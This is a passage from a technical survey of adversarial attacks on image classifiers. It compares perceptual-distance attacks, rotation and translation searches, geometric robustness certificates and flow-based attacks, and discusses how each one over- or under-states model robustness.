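| Attack | Outside the limit, cross-entropy | Success, cross-entropy | Outside the limit, margin loss | Success, margin loss |
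|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 5.4% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0.6% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

With the margin loss, PWCF found a valid error for every image, so the model's true robust accuracy at this limit is zero. LPA missed 3% of the errors and PPGD missed 61.5%. Switching LPA from the margin loss to cross-entropy lowered its success rate by 16.5 percentage points, much more than the 3-point gap between LPA and PWCF.

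The PPGD result in the table looks too weak. Laidlaw and colleagues measured 31.1% accuracy under PPGD for this kind of model, which corresponds to a success rate between 59% and 69%, depending on whether one counts images the model already misclassified. Their LPA result agrees closely with the table's. The PPGD runs may have used different settings, so the table probably overstates how far PPGD falls behind.

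Liang and colleagues also searched for the smallest LPIPS distance that causes an error on each of 85 images. All of these distances were far below 0.5, so they conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. But whether a budget is reasonable depends on how the perturbed images look to people, not on how badly a model does on them. A better objection to 0.5 is that a budget at which every model scores close to zero can't be used to rank models.

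The two strongest attacks, LPA and PWCF, also spread their changes over the pixels differently under the same LPIPS limit. Training on images from one optimizer may therefore leave a model vulnerable to the other. Liang and colleagues also doubt that PAT protects against unseen attacks in general, because an L1 attack with a budget of 1,200 reduced both a PAT model and an L2-trained model to 0% accuracy.

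### The price of generality

On Lp problems, PWCF took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically, but was little more effective. On a CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 80.87% under PWCF and 80.92% under Auto-PGD when each attack's results were combined across both losses. Pooling the two attacks lowered it to 80.77%.

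PWCF can also fail badly. With cross-entropy loss and an L∞ budget of 0.03, it left a model at 88.7% accuracy, while Auto-PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 69.4%. With the margin loss, PWCF reduced accuracy to 68.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to scaling, because the gradient of cross-entropy grows during the attack and comes to dominate the constraint.

Many distances have no second attack that could reveal such a failure. Liang and colleagues used a check that needs only one solver, and tried it on the L1.5 and L8 norms. For each of 60 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that causes an error, then ran fixed-budget attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times that distance.

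An error certainly exists within 1.2 times the distance found by the first search, because that search found one, but the fixed-budget attack missed it for 13% of images under L1.5 and 1% under L8. At 0.8 times the distance, the attack found errors for about 2% of images under L1.5 and 7% under L8, so the first search had overestimated the distance for those images by at least a quarter. The same check would work for LPIPS or Wasserstein distance.

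### The augmented Lagrangian attack

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It expresses the error condition as

$$h(z) = \frac{f_y(z)-\max_{i\ne y} f_i(z)}{f_{(1)}(z)-f_{(3)}(z)} < 0,$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, and $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value is negative only when the model misclassifies the image. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.

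The attack follows the gradient of $D(x,z)+P(h(z),\rho,\mu)$, where $D$ is the distance, $\mu$ the multiplier and $\rho$ the penalty weight. The penalty function is

$$P(h,\rho,\mu)=\begin{cases}\mu h+\mu\rho h^2+\tfrac16\rho^2h^3 & \text{if } h\ge0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & \text{if } h<0.\end{cases}$$

At each step, ALMA computes the slope of $P$ with respect to $h$ and moves the multiplier toward it:

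$$\mu \leftarrow \alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ and $\rho$ are both 1, and $\alpha=0.9$. If the model classifies the image correctly with $h=0.5$, the slope is 2.125 and the multiplier $\mu$ rises to about 1.11. If the model is wrong with $h=-0.5$, the slope is 0.44 and the multiplier falls to about 0.94. The attack therefore gives more weight to causing a misclassification while the model is right. Once the model is wrong, the distance gets more relative weight, and the image moves back toward the original.

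The smoothing prevents sudden jumps in $\mu$. On one MNIST digit, the smallest L2 change that the attack found was 1.71 with smoothing and 2.13 without it.

ALMA updates the penalty weight $\rho$ less often. Every ten steps, it multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if it has not yet found a misclassified image and $h$ has fallen by less than 5%. The attack returns the closest misclassified image from the whole run, even if the last image is classified correctly.

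For comparison, Rony and colleagues ran a penalty attack that tries nine fixed weights in turn, with 1,000 steps for each. The table shows the median distance each attack needed, geometrically averaged over three models per data set. The specialized attacks are LPA with a binary search over its budget, and PerC-AL, a color attack described below.

| Distance and data set | Specialized attack | Penalty, nine weights | ALMA, 100 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
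|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | 0.0539 | 0.0047 | 0.0247 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS, ImageNet | 0.0579 | 0.0207 | 0.0159 | 0.0113 |
| CIEDE2000, CIFAR-10 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet | 3.42 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

LPA needed nine times the LPIPS distance that ALMA did on CIFAR-10 and five times on ImageNet, for a similar amount of computation. LPA is therefore weak at small distances, although it is nearly as strong as PWCF at a limit of 0.5. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the median LPIPS distance was 0.064 with LPA and 0.018 with ALMA. At a limit of 0.02, at least half of the images would appear robust under LPA, although ALMA finds errors in at least half of all the images.

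The averages don't show that the penalty attack found smaller LPIPS distances than ALMA on all four adversarially trained models. On the CIFAR-10 model just mentioned, the penalty attack's median distance was 0.0064, about a third of ALMA's. It used roughly eight times as much computation, so ALMA remains the better choice when time is short, but the penalty attack is worth the extra time for a final evaluation of a defended model.

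### Color and structure as constraints

CIEDE2000 is a formula for how different two colors look to people. A difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, and one above 2 is noticeable at a glance. Zhao, Liu and Larson used it for attacks in 2020, adding up the differences over all pixels. They reasoned that people barely notice some large changes in RGB values, so a color-based attack can make bigger changes than an Lp attack without being seen. Their PerC-AL attack avoids a fixed penalty weight by alternating between two kinds of step. It raises the classification loss when the model classifies the image correctly and reduces the color difference when it misclassifies the image.

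PerC-AL needed three to five times the color difference that ALMA did, but this is weak evidence about alternating steps. Rony and colleagues found errors in the original CIEDE2000 code that produced wrong distances and gradients, another case where a programming error made models look more robust. On three of the four adversarially trained models, PerC-AL even did slightly worse with 1,000 steps than with 100, which is consistent with an attack that uses a faulty distance to pick its best image.

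SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used it as a constraint. With means $m$, variances $v$ and small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, SSIM is a product of two factors:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,z)=\underbrace{\frac{2m_xm_z+C_1}{m_x^2+m_z^2+C_1}}_{S_1}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,z)+C_2}{v_x+v_z+C_2}}_{S_2}.$$

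Limiting the product $S_1S_2$ gives a set that is awkward to work with, so Hameed and György limit each factor separately, requiring $S_1\ge\zeta_1$ and $S_2\ge\zeta_2$. The resulting set is convex, provided the search stays in a suitable region. Setting both limits to 0.99 guarantees an SSIM of at least 0.98, but excludes some images that meet this bound, such as those with $S_1=1$ and $S_2=0.98$.

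Their attack lowers the classification margin by gradient descent on the image while raising the multipliers of any violated constraints. Unlike ALMA, it has no extra penalty term and returns its last image, which may not satisfy the constraints. On CIFAR-10, with both limits at 0.99, SSIM was below 0.7 for 0.65% of the successful images against one defense.

On an adversarially trained MNIST model, the SSIM attack still succeeded on over 80% of digits with an SSIM of at least 0.8, while PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 succeeded on 7%. The model's robustness in an L∞ ball did not carry over to changes that leave a digit easy to read. The gap in success rates doesn't show that PGD was a weak optimizer, because the two threat sets differ.

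Hameed and György also show that Lp distances are a poor measure of legibility. Two attacks changed the same handwritten 3 by nearly identical amounts in L1, L2 and L∞, but one result was almost unrecognizable, with an SSIM of 0.39, while the other was still clearly a 3, with an SSIM of 0.58.

ALMA found misclassified images much closer to the originals. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, its median SSIM was above 0.9997. Hameed and György tested different models and may have computed SSIM differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Rony and colleagues knew of no other gradient-based SSIM attack to compare with ALMA, so it is unclear how much closer the nearest misclassified images are.

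### Fixed budgets and minimum distances

A minimum-distance attack returns, for each image, the smallest distance $d_i$ at which it found an error. The estimated robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d_i>\varepsilon$, so one run produces the whole curve. Unlike some of the Wasserstein results, this curve can't rise as the budget grows. Each $d_i$ is at least as large as the true smallest distance, so the curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy at every budget.

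This helps most when nobody knows the right budget, as with a new perceptual distance. But the choice of budget matters for familiar distances too. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places as the budget changed.

Fixed-budget attacks remain useful when a particular budget matters. Scionis and colleagues compared their pool of minimum-distance attacks with AutoAttack at the standard budgets on 13 models. The pool matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under L2, but on only five under L∞.

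Current evaluation suites hardly cover non-Lp distances. The RobustBench leaderboards rank models under L2 and L∞. The 2026 attack pools of Scionis and colleagues add L0 and L1. They include ALMA only for L1 and L2, although it also works with LPIPS, SSIM and CIEDE2000. Scionis and colleagues note that others could extend their method to semantic or patch-based changes, since it needs only a distance for each image. MultiRobustBench runs the perceptual attacks PPGD and LPA, but it dates from 2023.

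Like *DASH*, other recent work measures perceptual distance only after the attack. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, bounds its attacks in L∞ and then reports LPIPS. At a bound of 32/255, the average LPIPS is 0.40 (standard deviation 0.16), so some images probably exceed 0.5 and others are far below it. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures, including LPIPS, on the grounds that single measures can disagree and attacks can fool them.

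## Searching over rotations and translations

A rotation combined with a shift depends on only three numbers, so an attacker can try nearly every combination. We can then count the errors that this search finds and a gradient attack misses. Engstrom and colleagues first posted such a comparison in 2017.

### The threat set

Their transformation rotates the image by an angle $\theta$ around its center and then shifts it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$. The pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

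$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The angle may be up to 30 degrees in either direction. Each shift may be up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Projection only requires clipping the angle and the two shifts to their ranges.

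The new positions rarely fall exactly on pixel centers, so the attack interpolates between neighboring pixels. In one dimension, a point that lies a fraction $f$ of the way from pixel $k$ to pixel $k+1$ gets the value

$$(1-f)\,x_k + f\,x_{k+1}.$$

This has slope $x_{k+1}-x_k$ with respect to $f$, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shifts. But the slope depends only on the two nearest pixels and changes abruptly when the point passes a pixel center. The gradient therefore describes how the loss changes over movements of less than a pixel, while a 30-degree rotation moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by more than eight pixels.

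Rotating and shifting an image also pushes some of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. To check whether lost content caused the errors, they first added a black border so that nothing left the frame. A grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 15.4% for an ImageNet network. Networks trained with black filling did much worse when tested with gaps filled by mirrored pixels, and vice versa, so an evaluator has to treat the filling as part of the threat set.

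### Gradient steps, random draws and a grid

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The first-order attack starts from random parameters and takes 200 gradient steps, each 1% of the parameter range. Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or $5\times5\times31=775$ transformed images per input.

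The grid needs 775 forward passes through the network, and worst-of-10 needs ten, one for each random draw. The first-order attack needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one, the first-order attack takes about half as much as the grid and 40 times as much as worst-of-10.

| Data set and training | Unaltered images | First-order | Worst of 10 | Grid |
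|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ attacks | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
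| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

The standard CIFAR-10 network appears to have 62.7% robust accuracy when tested with the first-order attack alone. Its true robust accuracy is at most 2.8%, so the attack missed errors on about 60% of the test images. It missed errors on 54% of images for the standard MNIST network and 32% for the ImageNet one.

Relying on the first-order attack alone would also have misled anyone comparing models. Under that attack, the MNIST network trained on L∞ attacks looks slightly more robust than the standard one, but grid search reduces its accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard network.

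Even a single random transformation was about as effective as 200 gradient steps on two of the standard networks, leaving 60.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on ImageNet. In the last row of the table, the ImageNet network scored slightly higher under attack than on unaltered images, which is impossible with a competent attack. The threat set includes the unaltered image, so an attack that also tried zero rotation and zero shift would have left accuracy no higher than 66.0%.

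This suggests that the attack failed partly because of how it used its gradients. It ran all 200 steps from one starting point. Twenty runs of ten steps would have taken the same computation and would have included a worst-of-20 search, as long as the attack kept the worst image from each run. The table therefore shows that this first-order attack is weak, but not that gradients are useless here.

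### Many peaks in three dimensions

To see why the gradient attack got stuck, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the angle and the sideways shift. The plots show many peaks, a lot of them low. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. For 50 ImageNet images, they also marked every angle that caused an error. These angles often formed several ranges, separated by angles at which the model classified the image correctly.

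Which local maximum an attack reaches matters a great deal when it searches over rotations and translations, but hardly at all over an L∞ ball, where the local maxima have similar values. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the small number of rotation and translation parameters. That seems plausible, since a search over thousands of pixel values has many more directions in which to leave a poor region.

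Random draws are unaffected by the shape of the loss. If a share $q$ of the allowed transformations causes an error, then $k$ independent draws all miss with probability

$$(1-q)^k.$$

Ten draws miss 11% of the time when $q=0.2$ and 90% of the time when $q=0.01$. At $q=0.01$, it takes about 300 draws to find an error with 95% probability. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had few harmful transformations, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid points. This explains how ten draws can beat the gradient attack and still fall well short of grid search.

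Many errors also appear only when a rotation and a shift are combined. On the standard MNIST network, accuracy was 71.0% under a grid of rotations alone, 89.8% under a grid of shifts alone, and 26.0% under the combined grid. Even if the two separate searches had no errors in common, pooling their errors would have left accuracy at about 61%.

### Weak searches in training

Training on random rotations and shifts helped a lot on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but added less than two points of grid accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations worked better, raising grid accuracy from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet, but it made training about six times slower than usual. With a slightly wider training range and a majority vote over random transformations of each test image, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 82%.

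Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, confirmed that gradient attacks are weak on this threat set. They trained networks on images from a five-step gradient attack, then tested them with both a gradient attack and the same 775-point grid.

| Data set | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | Grid |
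|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 65.6% | 37.9% |

Yet the gradient attack was useful for training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst of ten random draws kept 71.2% accuracy under the grid search, and the gradient-trained network in the table came within two points of that. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for predicting differently on the original and transformed images, the best network trained with gradient steps reached 78.9%, compared with 77.5% for the best trained with ten draws.

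This differs from the Wasserstein results on MNIST, where training against projected Sinkhorn produced a model with almost no accuracy under attacks that use exact projection. The random starting points may explain the difference. Over many rounds of training, they cover a three-parameter space fairly well even if the gradient steps achieve little, whereas projected Sinkhorn returned images near the center of a very large set.

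### Errors between the grid points

A grid also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the model may fail at a transformation that the grid omits. Yang and colleagues reran some tests on a grid of 7,500 points, with ten values for each shift and 75 angles. For networks trained on the worst of ten draws, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.2% to 36.0% on CIFAR-100. They considered the drop too small to justify ten times the computation. If both grids are evenly spaced over the same range, the finer one omits most of the coarse grid's shifts, including zero, so counting failures on either grid might lower accuracy slightly further.

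The gaps between grid values are much wider on ImageNet. Five values between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, compared with 1.5 pixels on CIFAR-10. A two-degree rotation step moves the edge of an ImageNet picture by about five pixels, compared with about half a pixel on CIFAR-10. Objects in ImageNet photos cover more pixels, so the loss may change more slowly per pixel, but the 31.4% in the first table is still probably a looser bound than the 2.8% for CIFAR-10.

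*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) gives an example of a grid that misses errors. The paper tests XCiT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with shifts that wrap around the image edges. One version of the model, APS, has layers that make its output identical after any whole-pixel shift.

| XCiT-Small version | Unaltered images | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
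| Standard | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Both grids have $13\times13=169$ points, covering shifts of up to six pixels on the whole-pixel grid and up to three on the half-pixel grid. The APS model loses three percentage points on the half-pixel grid but would appear to lose nothing if tested only on the whole-pixel grid. The smaller XCiT-Nano version drops from 68.4% to 62.9% on the half-pixel grid.

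The half-pixel test is still easy for the APS model. Whole-pixel shifts don't change its predictions, so the 169 points amount to only four cases: no fractional shift, or a half-pixel shift horizontally, vertically or both. Michaeli and Soudry expect lower accuracy under arbitrary fractions of a pixel. Their alias-free model filters out fine detail that would change under fractional shifts, and it remains accurate on both grids. However, it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard model.

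The standard XCiT result also shows that a fairly modern network can lose 11 points to shifts of at most six pixels. The 2026 evidence on rotations is less direct. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports how well a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, outlines objects in photographs. The overlap score is 0.762 for unaltered images and 0.760 for images shifted with wraparound, but only 0.456 for images rotated by 90 degrees. These scores don't measure worst-case robustness to small rotations, because the transformations are fixed, with no search, and 90 degrees is far outside the 30-degree limit.

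### When the number of parameters grows

Grid search quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, for six parameters in all. Trying five values for each of the three new parameters would multiply the 775 grid points by 125, to nearly 97,000 images per input.

Barbany Mayor tried an evolution strategy to search with less computation. It draws new parameters from a normal distribution centered on the best ones so far. If the new parameters are better, it centers the distribution on them and multiplies the spread by 1.5. Otherwise, it divides the spread by $1.5^{1/4}$. The spread therefore stays constant on average when one draw in five is an improvement.

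The evolution strategy was a weaker attack than independent random draws. With three parameters on MNIST, a standard network kept 27.2% accuracy under the worst of 10 random draws and 37.6% under ten steps of the evolution strategy. Running it for a hundred steps did not help, leaving accuracy at 37.9%. Grid search reduced accuracy to 0%. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most harmful transformations lie near the limits of the allowed ranges, which a search starting in the middle seldom explores.

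With six parameters, measured accuracy depends heavily on the number of random draws. A network trained on the worst of ten draws kept 75.9% accuracy when tested with ten draws, but only 39.6% with 100, and more draws could lower it further. With three parameters, the same training gave 96.8% accuracy under ten draws and 87.2% under the grid, so the ten-draw test overstated robustness by much less.

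### Certificates that cover the gaps

A certificate can rule out errors between grid points by bounding how fast each pixel value changes with the angle. DeepG, a 2019 method, does this in three steps. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps and presents a faster version called Super-DeepG.

For each pixel, DeepG first samples some angles and fits a straight line that lies just below the pixel's value at all of them. It then computes a limit $L$ on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between the pixel value and the line can change. Finally, it cuts the range of angles into pieces of width $w$ and checks the gap at each midpoint $m_i$. Since no angle is more than $w/2$ from a midpoint,

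$$r(\theta) \ge \min_i r(m_i) - \frac{Lw}{2}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, DeepG lowers the line by that amount, which puts it below the pixel value at every angle. A second line bounds the pixel from above in the same way. A network verifier carries these bounds through the layers and checks whether the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

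The correction $Lw/2$ can be very small. Cohen and colleagues use a slope limit of $L = 29$ per radian for MNIST rotations. If a one-degree interval is cut into 250 pieces of width $w$, the correction is about 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Certifying an MNIST image for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 0.4 seconds instead of 211. The network classified 98 of the first 100 test images correctly, and the method certified all 98. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 74%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, and accuracy on unaltered images was 59%. Without an attack on the same network, one can't tell how much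 of that 41-point gap comes from real errors and how much from loose bounds.

Loose bounds can account for large gaps, because they make a model look less robust than it is. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier that runs 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use in training. But on the CIFAR-10 network above, Cohen and colleagues found that this verifier certified at most 23% of images, however finely they divided the angles.

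*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds another way, by replacing each straight line with a bent one. With six-degree intervals on MNIST, this certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. Super-DeepG reached 98% with one-degree intervals, so finer division helped more than a better line. These results cover one type of transformation at a time, on fairly small networks. With $N$ pieces per parameter, $d$ parameters need $N^d$ cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially with $d$, as it does for grids.

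### Global search on large networks

GeoRobust, from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, needs only the network's outputs and works on full-size ImageNet models. It treats the allowed parameters as a box, tests the center, and divides promising boxes into thirds. Let $\ell$ be the margin loss with its sign reversed, so that a negative value means an error. A box with center $c$ and size $\sigma$ is promising if, for some slope $K$, it has the lowest value of

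$$\ell(c) - K\sigma .$$

A small $K$ favors boxes whose centers are already close to an error, and a large $K$ favors big boxes that the search has hardly explored. Because the method considers every possible $K$, it searches both kinds of boxes and eventually divides every box. If the score's rate of change is bounded, the search approaches the global minimum, but the number of iterations needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

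GeoRobust also estimates how low the score could go inside the best box, using the steepest slope measured so far. An image counts as verified if this estimate is positive. This is weaker than a DeepG certificate, because the score could change more steeply between tested points, or the true minimum could be in another box.

With rotations, shifts and scaling combined, a ResNet-50 classified 46% of ImageNet images correctly under every transformation in a grid search, and GeoRobust also verified 46%. Random draws were only slightly weaker than the grid, with 49% of images still classified correctly. With shifts alone, the figure was 59% for the grid and 57% for GeoRobust. If GeoRobust's estimates are right, the true robust accuracy is between those two figures. The search took 4.5 seconds per image with four parameters.

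The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy is much wider for some networks. In a benchmark of 18 ImageNet models, the transformer Swin kept 34.6% accuracy under attack, but GeoRobust verified only 13.2%. For the large version of BEiT, another transformer, the figures were 65.6% and 58.2%. Ranking the models by accuracy under attack alone would hide how uncertain the Swin result is.

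H²V, a newer method from *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025), makes the search one-dimensional by running a single curve through the whole parameter space and searching along it, while refining an estimate of how fast the loss can change. Zhang and colleagues apply it to large ImageNet networks and to video classifiers, but acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly report an image as robust. Cohen and colleagues therefore class H²V as unsound, meaning that its reports of robustness are not proofs.

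## Optimizing displacement fields and color changes

A displacement field gives every pixel its own small shift. For a CIFAR-10 image, the field has 2,048 numbers, so the attacker has to use gradients instead of grid search. Color attacks of the same family have even more parameters.

### A flow with a penalty on roughness

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, built the attack known as StAdv. For each pixel $p$ of the new image, a flow vector $m_p$ points to the place $r = p + m_p$ in the original where the pixel gets its value. This place usually lies between pixel centers, so the attack mixes the four pixels around it:

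$$z_p = \sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|r_1-q_1|)(1-|r_2-q_2|).$$

The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole flow. As with rotations, this gradient reflects only the four nearest pixels. A pixel in the middle of a flat area therefore gets no gradient, which fits Xiao and colleagues' observation that the largest displacements in their flows were mostly near edges.

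StAdv then minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(z) + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \|m_p - m_q\|_2 ,$$

where $N(p)$ contains the neighbors of $p$. The first term is the lead of the best other label over the label the attacker wants, and it stops at zero once the wanted label wins. The second term penalizes neighbors that move differently. Xiao and colleagues set $\tau = 0.05$ and used L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton solver with a line search.

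On undefended networks, StAdv succeeded on at least 99.9% of MNIST digits and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images. On adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, while two pixel-value attacks with L∞ limits succeeded on at most 23%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that flow attacks are harder to defend against.

These rates don't measure robustness, because StAdv has no budget. Its penalty depends on differences between pixels' displacements, not on how far the pixels move. Shifting every pixel by the same amount therefore adds no penalty, even if the digit leaves the frame. A classifier gives all the resulting blank images the same label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten, so a perfect optimizer that only needed a wrong label could fool any MNIST model most of the time. The rates of 28% to 50% mostly reflect where L-BFGS stopped and how much weight $\tau$ gave the penalty.

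In 2,740 comparisons run by Xiao and colleagues, people picked the attacked image as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. But those were ImageNet-type photos, for which the attack had tried several values of $\tau$ to find the smallest deformation. On MNIST, even with the same tuning, the standard deviation of flow sizes was larger than their mean, so a single success rate mixes small changes with large ones.

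They also tested a simple defense that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block. It raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 45% to 50%. When they put the averaging inside the network and attacked the combined model, StAdv succeeded almost every time.

### ADef and its limit of three pixels

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, look for a small deformation directly. Let $g$ be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is negative at the start, and let $D_p$ be the slope of $g$ when pixel $p$ moves. If $g$ were linear in the flow, the smallest flow in the Euclidean sense that brings $g$ to zero would be

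$$m_p = -\frac{g}{\sum_q \|D_q\|_2^2}\, D_p .$$

ADef smooths this flow with a Gaussian filter, rescales it so that it still solves the linear equation, and deforms the image. It repeats this on the deformed image until the label changes, usually within four to seven rounds.

Unlike StAdv, ADef has a hard limit on displacement, but it applies the limit only at the end. A misclassified image counts as a success if no pixel has moved more than three pixels in total. Success rates on undefended MNIST and ImageNet networks were about 99% or higher. The largest displacement in each image averaged a little over one pixel on MNIST and about 0.6 pixels on ImageNet, so most successes were well within the limit.

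The limit matters more for robust models. ADef keeps the sum of squared displacements small, but the limit applies to the largest displacement. Suppose $g = -60$, one pixel has a slope of 10 and 99 others have a slope of 1. Without smoothing, the formula moves the first pixel by 3.02 and the others by 0.30, which counts as a failure because the first displacement exceeds the limit. Moving every pixel by 0.55 would close the same gap under the same linear approximation. An ADef failure is therefore weak evidence that no valid deformation exists.

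On an ImageNet network, smoothing the displacement field using a filter with a standard deviation of eight pixels also lowered the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 67.5%. Alaifari and colleagues note that a three-pixel limit on displacement may be too strict for such smooth fields, since a large photo can bend gently by more than that without looking wrong.

In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training with ADef surprisingly protected two networks against ADef less than training with L∞ attacks did. ADef fooled the networks on 54% and 45% of images after training with ADef, but on only 7% and 20% after training with L∞ attacks. One likely reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so its training images are barely misclassified, while PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. Alaifari and colleagues want to see the result repeated on ImageNet before drawing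 conclusions.

### One color function for every pixel

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, which changes pixels' colors instead of their positions. It applies one function $F$ to every pixel's color, so pixels that start with the same color end with the same color. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice such uniform changes less, which justifies a larger limit on the change to each pixel.

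The attack stores $F$ as a table of new colors on a three-dimensional grid and interpolates between the eight nearest grid colors. Each color channel of a grid color may change by at most $\varepsilon_k$. Interpolation averages the changes at the grid points, so clipping those changes is enough to project every color to within the limit. Laidlaw and Feizi also wanted a hard limit on how differently neighboring grid colors may change, but found it difficult to enforce, so they instead used a penalty like StAdv's, with a weight of 0.05.

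This leaves much of the threat set undefined, because the grid is fine. In CIELUV, a color space designed to match perceived differences, it has $16\times32\times32 = 16{,}384$ colors, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. Pixels whose colors are more than a grid cell apart can change independently, so without the penalty $F$ could alter many pixels almost individually, much as an L∞ attack does.

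Even the hard limit is uncertain. Laidlaw and Feizi set it to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe this as a change of up to 6 in brightness and 3 in each of the other two CIELUV coordinates. But their formula rescales those two coordinates from a range of 200, so 0.06 allows a change of up to 12 in each.

### Putting a hard bound on the flow

In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) turned StAdv into an attack with a fixed budget. They limited each coordinate of the flow to 1.6 pixels by clipping after every step, and replaced L-BFGS with at least 100 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size. Accuracy under the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy against all flows within this limit.

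The bounded version cut an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 81.3% to 14.0%, whereas the original StAdv had succeeded on only 49% of images against a similar network. The comparison is loose because the original attack aims for a particular wrong label, which is harder, and the networks were trained separately. Still, the bounded attack did more damage with less freedom, which suggests that the 49% figure was a poor measure of the network's robustness.

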